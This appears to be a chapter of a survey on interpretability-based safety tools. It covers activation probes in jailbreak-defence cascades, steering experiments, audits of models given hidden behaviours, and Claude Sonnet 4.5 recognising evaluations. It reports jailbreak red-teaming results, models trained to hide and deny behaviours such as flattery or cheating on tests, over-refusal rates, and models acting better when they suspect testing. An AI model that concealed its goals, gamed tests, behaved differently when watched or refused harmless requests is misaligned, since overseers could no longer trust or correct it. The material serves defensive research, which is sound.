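1. As Claude Sonnet 4.5 writes, the probe reads its activations at every layer and updates a running score.
2. If the score passes a threshold, the exchange goes to a text classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model.
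3. The system combines the two scores and refuses if the result is too high:

   final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Suppose the probe's score is 3, the classifier's is −4, and the cut-off for refusing is 0. The final score is 1.65 − 1.80 = −0.15, so the answer continues. If the classifier's score were −2, the final score would be 0.75 and the system would stop the answer. Unlike Gemini's cascade, this one never refuses on the probe's score alone, and it still counts that score after the classifier has run. Neither cascade can catch a harmful exchange that the probe scores as clearly safe.

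A probe that judges unfinished answers is trained on labels that each describe a whole exchange. A harmful answer may begin with several harmless sentences, and if training treated every token in that answer as harmful, the probe would learn to flag ordinary openings. Cunningham and colleagues average the scores over 16 tokens at a time, so that one odd token can't trigger a flag. They also weight the error at each position by exp(score), rescaled so the weights add up to 1, which makes higher-scoring positions count more.

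Suppose the averaged scores at three points in an answer are −3, −3 and 2. The weights are then about 0.7%, 0.7% and 98.7%. If the exchange is harmful, training mainly penalises the probe for too low a third score and hardly penalises it for treating the opening as harmless. If the exchange is harmless, nearly all the penalty falls on the third score, which would have caused a false alarm. The probe missed more attacks without the averaging and the weighting.

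### What the probe saved, and what it added

The table compares the four systems, with compute measured relative to Anthropic's version of the older pair of classifiers. An attack counts as a serious weakness if it got answers to more than five of eight dangerous test questions, each at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's.

| System | Compute | Serious weaknesses found | Real traffic refused |
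|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two language models | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with a probe | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The final system needs about 40 times less compute than the exchange classifier. Some of that reduction comes from newer models and better engineering, but the last drop, from 27.8 to 3.5, is mostly due to the probe. The small language model had used 77% of the cascade's compute, and the probe cut that part to almost nothing. The probe also sent only 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, compared with about 10% before. Together, these two changes are enough to explain all of that drop.

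The refusal rate comes from a *shadow deployment* on a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic in December 2025, meaning the system ran on real requests but couldn't act on them. It would have refused 0.05% of them. Some of those may have been harmful, so the rate of false refusals is at most 0.05%, and nobody has published the exact figure. The original Constitutional Classifiers refused 0.38% of traffic. The improvement came from changes made before the probe was added, since the two systems in the middle rows, which have no probe, refused slightly less than the new one. In separate tests, the probe was also more likely than the text classifiers to flag harmless scientific requests, which would particularly affect biologists and chemists.

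People tried to break the final system for about 1,700 hours, with rewards of up to $35,000. They found one serious weakness and no single attack that worked on all eight questions. This is the lowest rate of the four, but at the previous cascade's rate we would expect only 1.7 weaknesses in the same number of attempts, so finding one is no evidence of an improvement. At the oldest system's rate we would expect 3.7, and would see one or none about 12% of the time. These estimates treat attempts as independent, which they aren't quite. The campaigns also differed in their questions, rewards and protected models. Experts working outside the reward programme broke the previous cascade on all the questions, with a lot of effort and automated tools, and the paper reports no equivalent test of the final system.

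I find the tests on saved attacks more informative about what the probe adds, because they ran every classifier on the same 7,000 or so exchanges. The researchers set each classifier to refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations. The probe stopped more attacks than the small language model and nearly as many as the Haiku classifier. Combining the probe with the Haiku classifier worked much better than either alone, while adding the small language model to the Haiku classifier helped only a little. The two text classifiers tended to make the same mistakes, and the probe made different ones.

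So the probe seems to do more than save money, but it isn't clear that the added benefit comes from reading internals as such. In these tests the probe read the activations of Claude Sonnet 4, a more capable model than Haiku, and it may have benefited from that model's better understanding of the text. Comparing the probe with a text classifier fine-tuned from Sonnet would help settle this. Even if that classifier performed better, the probe would remain useful because the classifier would be too expensive to run on everything.

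### Use in real products

Google's paper reports that its findings informed the successful deployment of probes to detect misuse in public versions of Gemini. It doesn't specify which probe design is in use, how often the probe flags a request, or what happens when it does. The error rates above come from test sets, not live traffic.

Anthropic's evidence is closer to real use in one respect, because it includes a refusal rate on real requests. But that rate comes from a shadow deployment, which measures what a guardrail would have done, and the paper doesn't separately report results from letting this version block users.

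Neither company has published a measurement of how much its probes reduce harm. In principle, they could check whether fewer accounts obtain dangerous help after a probe goes live, or whether attackers give up or move to another service. Both are hard to measure when serious misuse is rare and successful attackers have reason to stay quiet. For now, the papers show that probes are accurate enough and need little enough compute for two large developers to take them seriously as part of a guardrail.

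### Flag conversations where a lot is at stake

A developer may also want to know when a model's output could have serious consequences, even if the user has done nothing wrong. McKenzie and colleagues trained probes to detect these *high-stakes* interactions, such as requests for medical or investment advice. A flagged interaction could get a closer check instead of a refusal.

GPT-4o wrote and labelled the training examples. The researchers tested the probes on six outside datasets, including medical notes, conversations about mental health, and tasks that use software tools. The best probes had an average AUROC above 0.91, about the same as language models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, while using roughly a million times less compute. The researchers had removed examples whose stakes GPT-4o labelled ambiguous, which probably made the test easier than real conversations.

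The probe is also less ready for use than its AUROC suggests. At a false alarm rate of 1%, the best probe caught only 43% of high-stakes conversations, and the best language model caught 55%. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that neither could work alone where false alarms directly affect users.

The best ways of combining token scores here were attention, the mean, and an average that gives more weight to higher scores. Taking the maximum did worse on most of the datasets, though it did better on long prompts to Gemini. Whether a conversation is high-stakes often depends on the whole conversation, while an attack can be a few lines in a million tokens of code. Developers should therefore choose a method that suits what the probe is meant to detect, and test it on prompts as long as the ones users send.

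Single words could mislead the probe. It rated a question about collecting a food delivery through emergency exit doors as high-stakes, but not after the researchers deleted "emergency". Jokes sometimes lowered the scores of high-stakes conversations.

Retraining the probe on as few as 32 labelled examples from the setting where it would be used clearly improved it. With more examples, it outperformed Llama 3.3 70B, the best of the language models that were prompted but not fine-tuned. The researchers did not give the fine-tuned models the same extra examples, so we don't know whether those models would gain more from them than the probe did.

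McKenzie and colleagues also built a cascade that sends the cases whose scores are closest to the median to a language model and averages the two scores. With a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B as the second stage, sending 40% of cases was as accurate as sending all of them. This rule suits their test sets, where half the conversations are high-stakes, so the median falls among the doubtful cases. In ordinary traffic, the median conversation is probably plainly harmless, and the rule would send such conversations to the language model unnecessarily. Thresholds like those in Gemini's cascade would make more sense there.

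### Write blocking rules from SAE features

A probe's score doesn't show why the probe flagged a request. In *LLMSymGuard*, Aswal and Hudelot (2025) tried to build a human-readable guardrail from logical rules about which SAE features are active.

One prompt filter uses an SAE with 8,192 features, trained on activations from the first layer of Llama 3.2 1B on 1,500 harmful prompts. Most features were hardly ever active. Of the remaining 473, GPT-4.1 helped separate 339 that responded to punctuation, filler words or stock phrases from 134 that responded to meaningful content. The best rule blocks a prompt if at least eight of those 134 are unusually active on the same token.

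| Guardrail | Harmful prompts blocked | Safe prompts blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own refusals | 21.6% | 1.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B, a text classifier | 39.2% | 0% |
| Any one feature active | 92.8% | 91.2% |
| Eight features active on one token | 78.8% | 21.6% |

The best rule blocks twice as many harmful prompts as Llama Guard, but it also blocks more than a fifth of safe ones. Out of a million mostly harmless requests, it would needlessly refuse over 200,000. The comparison would be more useful if the researchers had adjusted the guardrails to block the same share of safe prompts. They tested only 250 prompts of each kind and describe the work as a proof of concept.

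The rules are also less readable than they sound. Of the 134 meaningful features, 131 responded strongly to prompts about illegal and dangerous activities, and all 134 responded to several categories of harm. A reviewer who reads that "eight of these features are active" therefore learns little about what is wrong with a prompt. This may be partly because the SAE was trained only on harmful prompts, and because the researchers picked features for being meaningful without checking whether they stay inactive on harmless text. They also didn't compare the rules with an ordinary probe on the same activations.

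### Catch invented names and dates as they appear

Probes can screen for mistakes as well as misuse. Prasad and colleagues' system, described earlier, checks factual claims, so it must first find where each claim begins and ends. Obeso and colleagues look for invented *entities* such as names, dates and citations, which are a simpler target. Entities have clear boundaries, so a probe can flag an invented one while the model is still writing the sentence.

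To get labels, they had models write long factual answers and asked Claude 4 Sonnet to look up every entity on the web. Any entity it couldn't support counted as a hallucination. They then trained the probe to predict the probability that each token belongs to a hallucinated entity. An entity's score is the highest probability among its tokens.

Often only part of a phrase labelled false is wrong. In "born in 2002", the mistake may be only in the last two digits. Early in training, the probe learns from every token's label. Later, training puts more and more weight on the highest score in each phrase, so the probe needs to give only one token in a false phrase a high score, but must give every token in a true phrase a low score.

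On long answers from Llama 3.3 70B, a linear probe reached an AUROC of 0.87. Semantic entropy, which samples several answers and measures how much their meanings differ, reached 0.71 and takes much more compute. But the probe was trained on thousands of checked answers, while semantic entropy involves no such training. Comparing the probe with a text classifier trained on the same labels would have been a harder test.

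Adding LoRA weights to the model and training them along with the probe raised the AUROC to 0.90. These weights can change what the model writes, so the researchers added a penalty to limit that. The gain was only 0.03, so many developers would probably prefer the plain probe, which doesn't change the model's answers. *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) replaces the linear probe with a small neural network and reports better detection of hallucinated tokens.

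Labelling errors limit how far anyone can trust these scores. A person who checked 50 entities agreed with Claude on 84% of them. When the researchers planted known errors in passages from Wikipedia, the labelling process found 81% of the errors and wrongly marked 16% of the unchanged entities as false. A probe trained on such labels may learn to flag facts, such as the names of obscure people, merely because they are hard to look up.

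Probes trained on one model could also detect hallucinations in text written by other models, so a developer can reuse an expensive set of labels. This also suggests that much of the information a probe uses is available to any capable model that reads the text, and that the probe doesn't depend on detecting the writing model's internal uncertainty.

In a first test of how to use the warnings, Obeso and colleagues had the model decline to answer when the probe detected a high risk of hallucination. The answers it did give were more reliable, but it also withheld some correct ones. A developer might therefore do better to mark the doubtful name or date and let the reader check it.

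## Test whether the intervention improved safety

A better safety score after an intervention doesn't show that the internal signal was responsible. The score may have improved because the model was disturbed, because it trained on less data, or by luck. A developer can separate these explanations by adding checks in this order:

1. *A random control.* Use several random directions of the same length at the same layer. For a data filter, delete the same number of examples at random.
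2. *A simpler rival.* Try a prompt, a keyword filter or a language model that reads the text. On OLMo 2's preference data, for example, a language model came close to the activation method.
3. *Several safety benchmarks.* Preventative steering improved some and worsened others.
4. *Over-refusal and general ability.* Check that the model still answers harmless requests and does its intended job.
5. *Repeated training runs.* Two runs on the same data can give noticeably different models.
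6. *Data unlike the training set.* Use new kinds of harm, new attacks or a new subject.

### A worked example

In a made-up example, a developer has 10,000 fine-tuning examples, some of which contain reckless advice. The developer scores them with a persona vector for recklessness and deletes the 1,000 with the highest scores. For comparison, the developer takes a separate copy of the original data and deletes 1,000 examples at random, or the 1,000 that a language model rates most harmful.

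| Measure | All data | Vector filter | Random deletion | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned answers, first run | 20% | 12% | 17% | 13% |
| HarmBench attack success | 15% | 9% | 14% | 13% |
| Harmless requests refused | 4% | 11% | 4% | 5% |
| Accuracy on the intended task | 80% | 78% | 80% | 80% |
| Misaligned answers, average of five runs | 19% | 14% | 17% | 13% |
| Misaligned answers, insecure code data | 24% | 22% | 22% | 12% |

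The vector filter cuts misaligned answers from 20% to 12%. Random deletion cuts them to 17%, so the choice of examples explains only five points of the vector filter's eight-point reduction. The language model cuts them to 13%, one point short of the vector filter's result.

The vector filter looks better again on HarmBench, where it beats the language model by four points. But the next row shows that the filtered model refuses almost three times as many harmless requests as before, so it may simply be refusing more requests of every kind. Its accuracy also fell by two points.

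Over repeated training runs, the language model does better than the vector filter, averaging 13% against 14%. If results vary between runs with a standard deviation of 2 points, the standard error of the difference between two five-run averages is √(2²/5 + 2²/5), or about 1.3 points. The vector filter's three-point advantage over random deletion is therefore probably real, but its one-point disadvantage against the language model could easily be noise.

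In the last row, the bad examples contain insecure code instead of reckless advice. The vector filter does no better than chance there, while the language model still halves the misalignment. A developer who looked only at the first row would have chosen the wrong filter.

### Steering against prompting

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) ran the second check on a large scale. It compared methods for detecting a concept in text and for making the model write about it, using 500 concepts for each of four layers, two in Gemma 2 2B and two in Gemma 2 9B. Most of the internal methods learned from 144 synthetic examples per concept, while the SAE features came from a public collection with labels written by a language model.

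For steering, a judge model gave each answer three separate scores of 0, 1 or 2, for containing the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so an answer that gets 0 on any of them gets 0 overall. Scores of 2, 2 and 1 give 3 / (½ + ½ + 1) = 1.5.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting a language model | 0.929 | 0.894 |
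| LoRA fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not applicable |

ReFT-r1, Wu and colleagues' own method, trains a single direction both to detect a concept and to steer the model toward it. It steered the smaller model nearly as well as prompting did at one of the two layers, but fell far behind on the larger model, where prompting worked much better than it had on the smaller one.

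The linear probe is one of the best detectors but one of the worst ways to steer. The toy model at the start illustrated this gap between predicting and causing. The last row shows that counting words comes within 0.03 of the best internal method at detection, so a high AUROC on synthetic text may be weak evidence of what a probe adds.

AxBench measures whether a model can work a topic into its answers when no attacker is trying to stop it, so it doesn't settle which method is safer. A user can try to override a model's instructions through the prompt, but can't remove a steering vector that way.

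Wu and colleagues suspected that poor labels partly explained the SAE results. When they used the training examples to pick the best feature for each concept, detection rose to 0.917, but steering didn't improve. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, got better results by labelling features from the tags that people put on Stack Exchange posts. On several forums, SAE steering of Gemma 2 9B scored about as well as AxBench's LoRA baseline, but below prompting.

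The improvement is real, but the comparison slightly favors SAEs. Jørgensen and Hansen kept the 50 feature-and-tag pairs that matched best, so they in effect chose the test concepts to suit the SAE's features. A developer worried about a particular hazard, by contrast, has to use the closest feature available. The LoRA figure also comes from the original concepts, and LoRA might have scored higher on the new ones, as prompting did. Jørgensen and Hansen describe feature steering as "controlled damage" to the model and expect it to be more useful in research than in products.

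### SAE probes against plain probes

Detecting harmful requests is closer to a real safety task, and probes have already performed well at it compared with language models. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether SAE features would improve these probes. They expected a probe restricted to a few meaningful features to ignore accidental patterns in its training data and so handle new attacks better.

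The researchers trained probes on about 4,000 prompts to Gemma 2 9B, with harmful prompts from HarmBench and harmless ones from Alpaca. They put some of the harmful prompts inside jailbreaks. They also made harmless prompts that look harmful, for instance by asking only how many words a dangerous request contains. The final test used other datasets, two new jailbreaks and two new ways of making harmless prompts look harmful.

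The plain linear probe reached an AUROC of 0.999 on this unfamiliar data. A single SAE feature couldn't fit the training set. A probe on about 20 features fit it but did distinctly worse than the plain probe on the new attacks, though the researchers had predicted the opposite. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

Part of the problem is that the SAE loses information. When the researchers trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstructions instead of the original activations, the probe's AUROC fell by about 0.002 on familiar prompts and by 0.04 to 0.05 on unfamiliar ones. An SAE can therefore look almost lossless if researchers skip the sixth check.

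The comparison understates one benefit of the SAE. The researchers noticed from an SAE feature for question marks that only their harmless prompts contained questions, and they corrected this before training the probes. Otherwise, the plain probe might have learned to detect question marks. But Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) report in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that simple methods without an SAE find such patterns about as well. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they write that promising SAE results repeatedly misled them and disappeared once they found a strong baseline.

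Sam Marks, who works on interpretability at Anthropic, replied that even a perfect SAE might fail Smith and colleagues' test. He thought the test measured whether classifiers generalise better when they use only a few concepts, and he had no strong reason to expect that they would. He would rather see a person inspect the features and exclude the irrelevant ones, since that makes use of people's ability to understand them. A member of the DeepMind team answered that the probing result was only one of several failures that had changed the team's mind, and that if SAEs were as good as people hoped, it shouldn't be so hard to find tasks where they outperform other methods.

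### Finding behaviours that nobody has named

All of these tests start from a known concept. An auditor looking for hidden problems doesn't have one, and people expect interpretability to have an advantage in this case. To test that expectation, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, built 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Each version has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering every user or quietly favouring Russia's interests, and was trained not to admit it.

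Sheshadri and colleagues used two methods to plant the behaviour (example conversations, or invented documents describing the model) and two methods to train the model not to confess it. The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, which could chat with the model and use one extra tool. It then made ten guesses and succeeded if any was right. The researchers ran the auditor 16 times on each model with each tool.

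With chat alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool raised this to 58.0% by having a second language model write many opening passages, which the target continued as plain text, outside the chat format. This tool doesn't read activations. When the agent had to write the openings itself, the technique brought no improvement, and in two-thirds of runs the agent never tried it.

The five tools that use internals raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, those trained on documents with the weaker training against confession. For both groups with the stronger training, the success rate was three to four points lower than with chat alone. Steering the target towards honesty was the worst tool overall, at 22.3%, because the target often confessed to faults it didn't have and the agent followed these false leads.

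Tools that use a model's internals sometimes helped the agent much more than chat did. In one group, the agent found a hidden bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs using chat, 8 using SAE features, and 14 using a model trained to describe activations in words. But it found the bias in 15 runs with each of two tools that don't use internals.

The two kinds of tool didn't get quite the same inputs, however. The tools that read activations used 50 generic prompts, while the best tools generated varied prompts and could take hints from the agent. A hidden bias about legislation may not show up in the activations until a prompt mentions legislation, so the next comparison should give both kinds of tool the same prompts. Sheshadri and colleagues also found that the agent often failed to use the evidence it had. For example, it saw SAE features about competitive programming but didn't work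 out that the model cheats on programming tests. A more capable agent might use such clues better.

Auditors should be concerned that no tool improved on plain chat by more than 2.1 points on the hardest group of models, which were trained on conversations and received the stronger training against confession.

### What tests of emergent misalignment can miss

Researchers have judged several of the interventions described earlier mainly by whether they prevent or reverse emergent misalignment. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) show in *An Emergent Mirage* that such a test can easily mislead. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice, then on safe answers to the same questions, then on the risky advice again. During this training, they sampled 50 answers to each of eight harmless questions.

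The model's apparent rapid recovery after 40 safe examples largely disappeared once the researchers matched the lengths of the safe and risky answers. The safe answers had originally been much longer, and the model had stayed well behaved even when the bad advice returned. With the lengths matched, the bad advice misaligned the model again.

Matching answer lengths is therefore an important control when testing any repair. In Epifano's experiments, the corrected medical answers were similar in length to the bad ones, so this problem is less likely to affect those results. The experiment in which GPT-4o recovered rapidly after 120 good examples would be worth repeating with matched lengths.

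Rao and colleagues also tried StrongREJECT and saw no strong sign of misalignment, which fits the earlier point that a misaligned model may still refuse openly harmful requests. Conversely, a developer who tests an intervention only on emergent misalignment learns little about jailbreaks.

Rao and colleagues also looked for an internal warning sign. Earlier work had reported that the weights added by LoRA change direction abruptly as a model becomes misaligned. They saw one such turn, around step 200 of the first round, but it didn't coincide with the change in behaviour and didn't recur in later rounds.

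Their own evidence is limited because it comes from one base model and mostly one dataset, and they report no repeated runs. They claim only that existing demonstrations may make emergent misalignment look more robust than it is, not that it is unreal.

### When the model recognises the test

Every behavioural test relies on the model acting the same way when it isn't being tested. Anthropic had reason to doubt this for Claude Sonnet 4.5. One test consists of 100 invented scenarios that tempt the model to misbehave, for example by deleting incriminating files. The model never misbehaved, but in over 80% of its answers it remarked that the situation looked like a test.

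Anthropic's 2025 *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes an attempt to find out how much this mattered. The researchers collected ten SAE features with labels such as "Fake or suspicious content" and derived four vectors from contrasting prompts, such as one that calls a scenario fictional and one that calls it real. They steered the model away from one vector at a time, at every token.

| Test | Remarks about being tested, unsteered | Misaligned actions, unsteered | Misaligned actions, steered | Claude Sonnet 4, unsteered |
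|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tempting scenarios | over 80% | 0% | up to 8–9% | about 11% |
| Research sabotage | 100% | 0% | up to a few percent | over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | not given |

Steering away from ten random SAE features at the same strength produced no misaligned actions in the tempting scenarios. This random control makes it unlikely that any strong disturbance would have had the same effect. It doesn't rule out that the chosen vectors also represent something about ethics, or that they impair the model's reasoning in a particular way. Anthropic considers the first possibility unlikely but can't exclude it.

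The 8–9% figure is the highest result from 14 vectors, at strengths the researchers tuned to produce large effects, so it isn't a corrected misalignment rate. Most of the vectors gave 1–5% or nothing. Recognising tests seems to explain some of Sonnet 4.5's good behaviour, but probably not most of it, since even the steered model did better than its predecessor.

Nobody knows how Claude would have behaved if those scenarios had been real. In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed*, Hua and colleagues avoided this problem by training a model to add type hints to its Python code only during tests. They therefore knew that it omitted type hints in deployment, and could confirm that a steering vector made it omit them in a test too. This is good evidence that the method can work, although the researchers had trained the behavior into the model themselves.

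Later Claude models raised the same problem. Anthropic withheld the full results of its blackmail, murder and framing scenarios for Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model so often recognised them as tests, according to the system card passage Willison quotes. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview (2026), reports that suppressing test awareness and related concepts made the model cooperate more with misuse but had limited effects on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation. The effect of suppression seems to depend a lot on which behaviour the test measures.

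Training can teach a model to recognize when it is being tested, so an intervention may reduce bad actions mainly in tests. Suppose, with invented figures, that an intervention lowers the rate of bad actions from 10% to 2%, but only from 12% to 11% when the developer steers the model to suppress test recognition. The intervention has then mostly made the model more likely to suspect a test. The developer needs to steer the model from before and after the intervention, and to repeat this with random directions as a control, because one version may tolerate steering better than the other.

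### Whether interpretability earns its cost

In December 2025, the Google DeepMind team behind the SAE probe study published *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which explains why the team shifted from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks to working on problems that matter for safety now. The team wants researchers to try simple methods first and to measure progress on *proxy tasks*, which stand in for the real goal and have an objective score. It spent much of 2024 making SAEs reconstruct activations more accurately, and now thinks it would have learned much more from tasks like detecting harmful intent.

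Steering Claude Sonnet 4.5 is the team's leading example of interpretability solving a practical problem. It's a good example because suppressing a concept inside the model is hard to replicate without access to its internals. But the post goes too far in treating the 8% as the model's true misalignment. The argument would also be more convincing with a comparison to a simpler method, such as rewriting the scenarios to look more realistic.

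Two commenters criticised *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* for opposite reasons. One thinks the team has become too practical, since scientists like Newton and Darwin couldn't have predicted how their discoveries would be used, and researchers who aim only to reduce risk a little at a time won't solve alignment. Others replied that most progress is incremental. The second commenter, who has been sceptical of this research for years, sees the change of direction as an admission that the critics were right and thinks the community should have foreseen it.

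Marks thinks most of interpretability's value lies in cases where a developer can't collect data that separates the good mechanism from the bad one. For example, a model that tells people the truth and one that tells them what they already believe may give identical answers whenever people can check the answers. He cites an experiment in which researchers stopped a classifier from using gender to guess people's occupations by removing the relevant SAE features, without using any gender labels. He concedes that deleting gendered words also worked well. A DeepMind researcher asked whether developers would ever lack data that separates the two mechanisms if they put as much effort into creating it as into interpretability.

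Some of the disagreement is about what counts as interpretability. Marks argues that a linear probe used only as a classifier doesn't, because nobody has to understand the direction. On that definition, Smith and colleagues' result is evidence against the whole field of interpretability. For a developer, it is more useful to compare how much compute the methods need. A plain probe needs so little that even a modest benefit justifies using it. An SAE takes a lot of compute to train before it can be used, and so far its clearest successes are in suggesting hypotheses that people then test by other means.

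*Balancing Rigor and Utility*, which broadly supports the pragmatic approach, points out that a proxy task can stop tracking the real goal without anyone noticing. This problem applies to every test in this section. Sonnet 4.5's perfect score was an example, and Anthropic had an unusually clear clue because the model's outputs repeatedly included statements that it was being tested.
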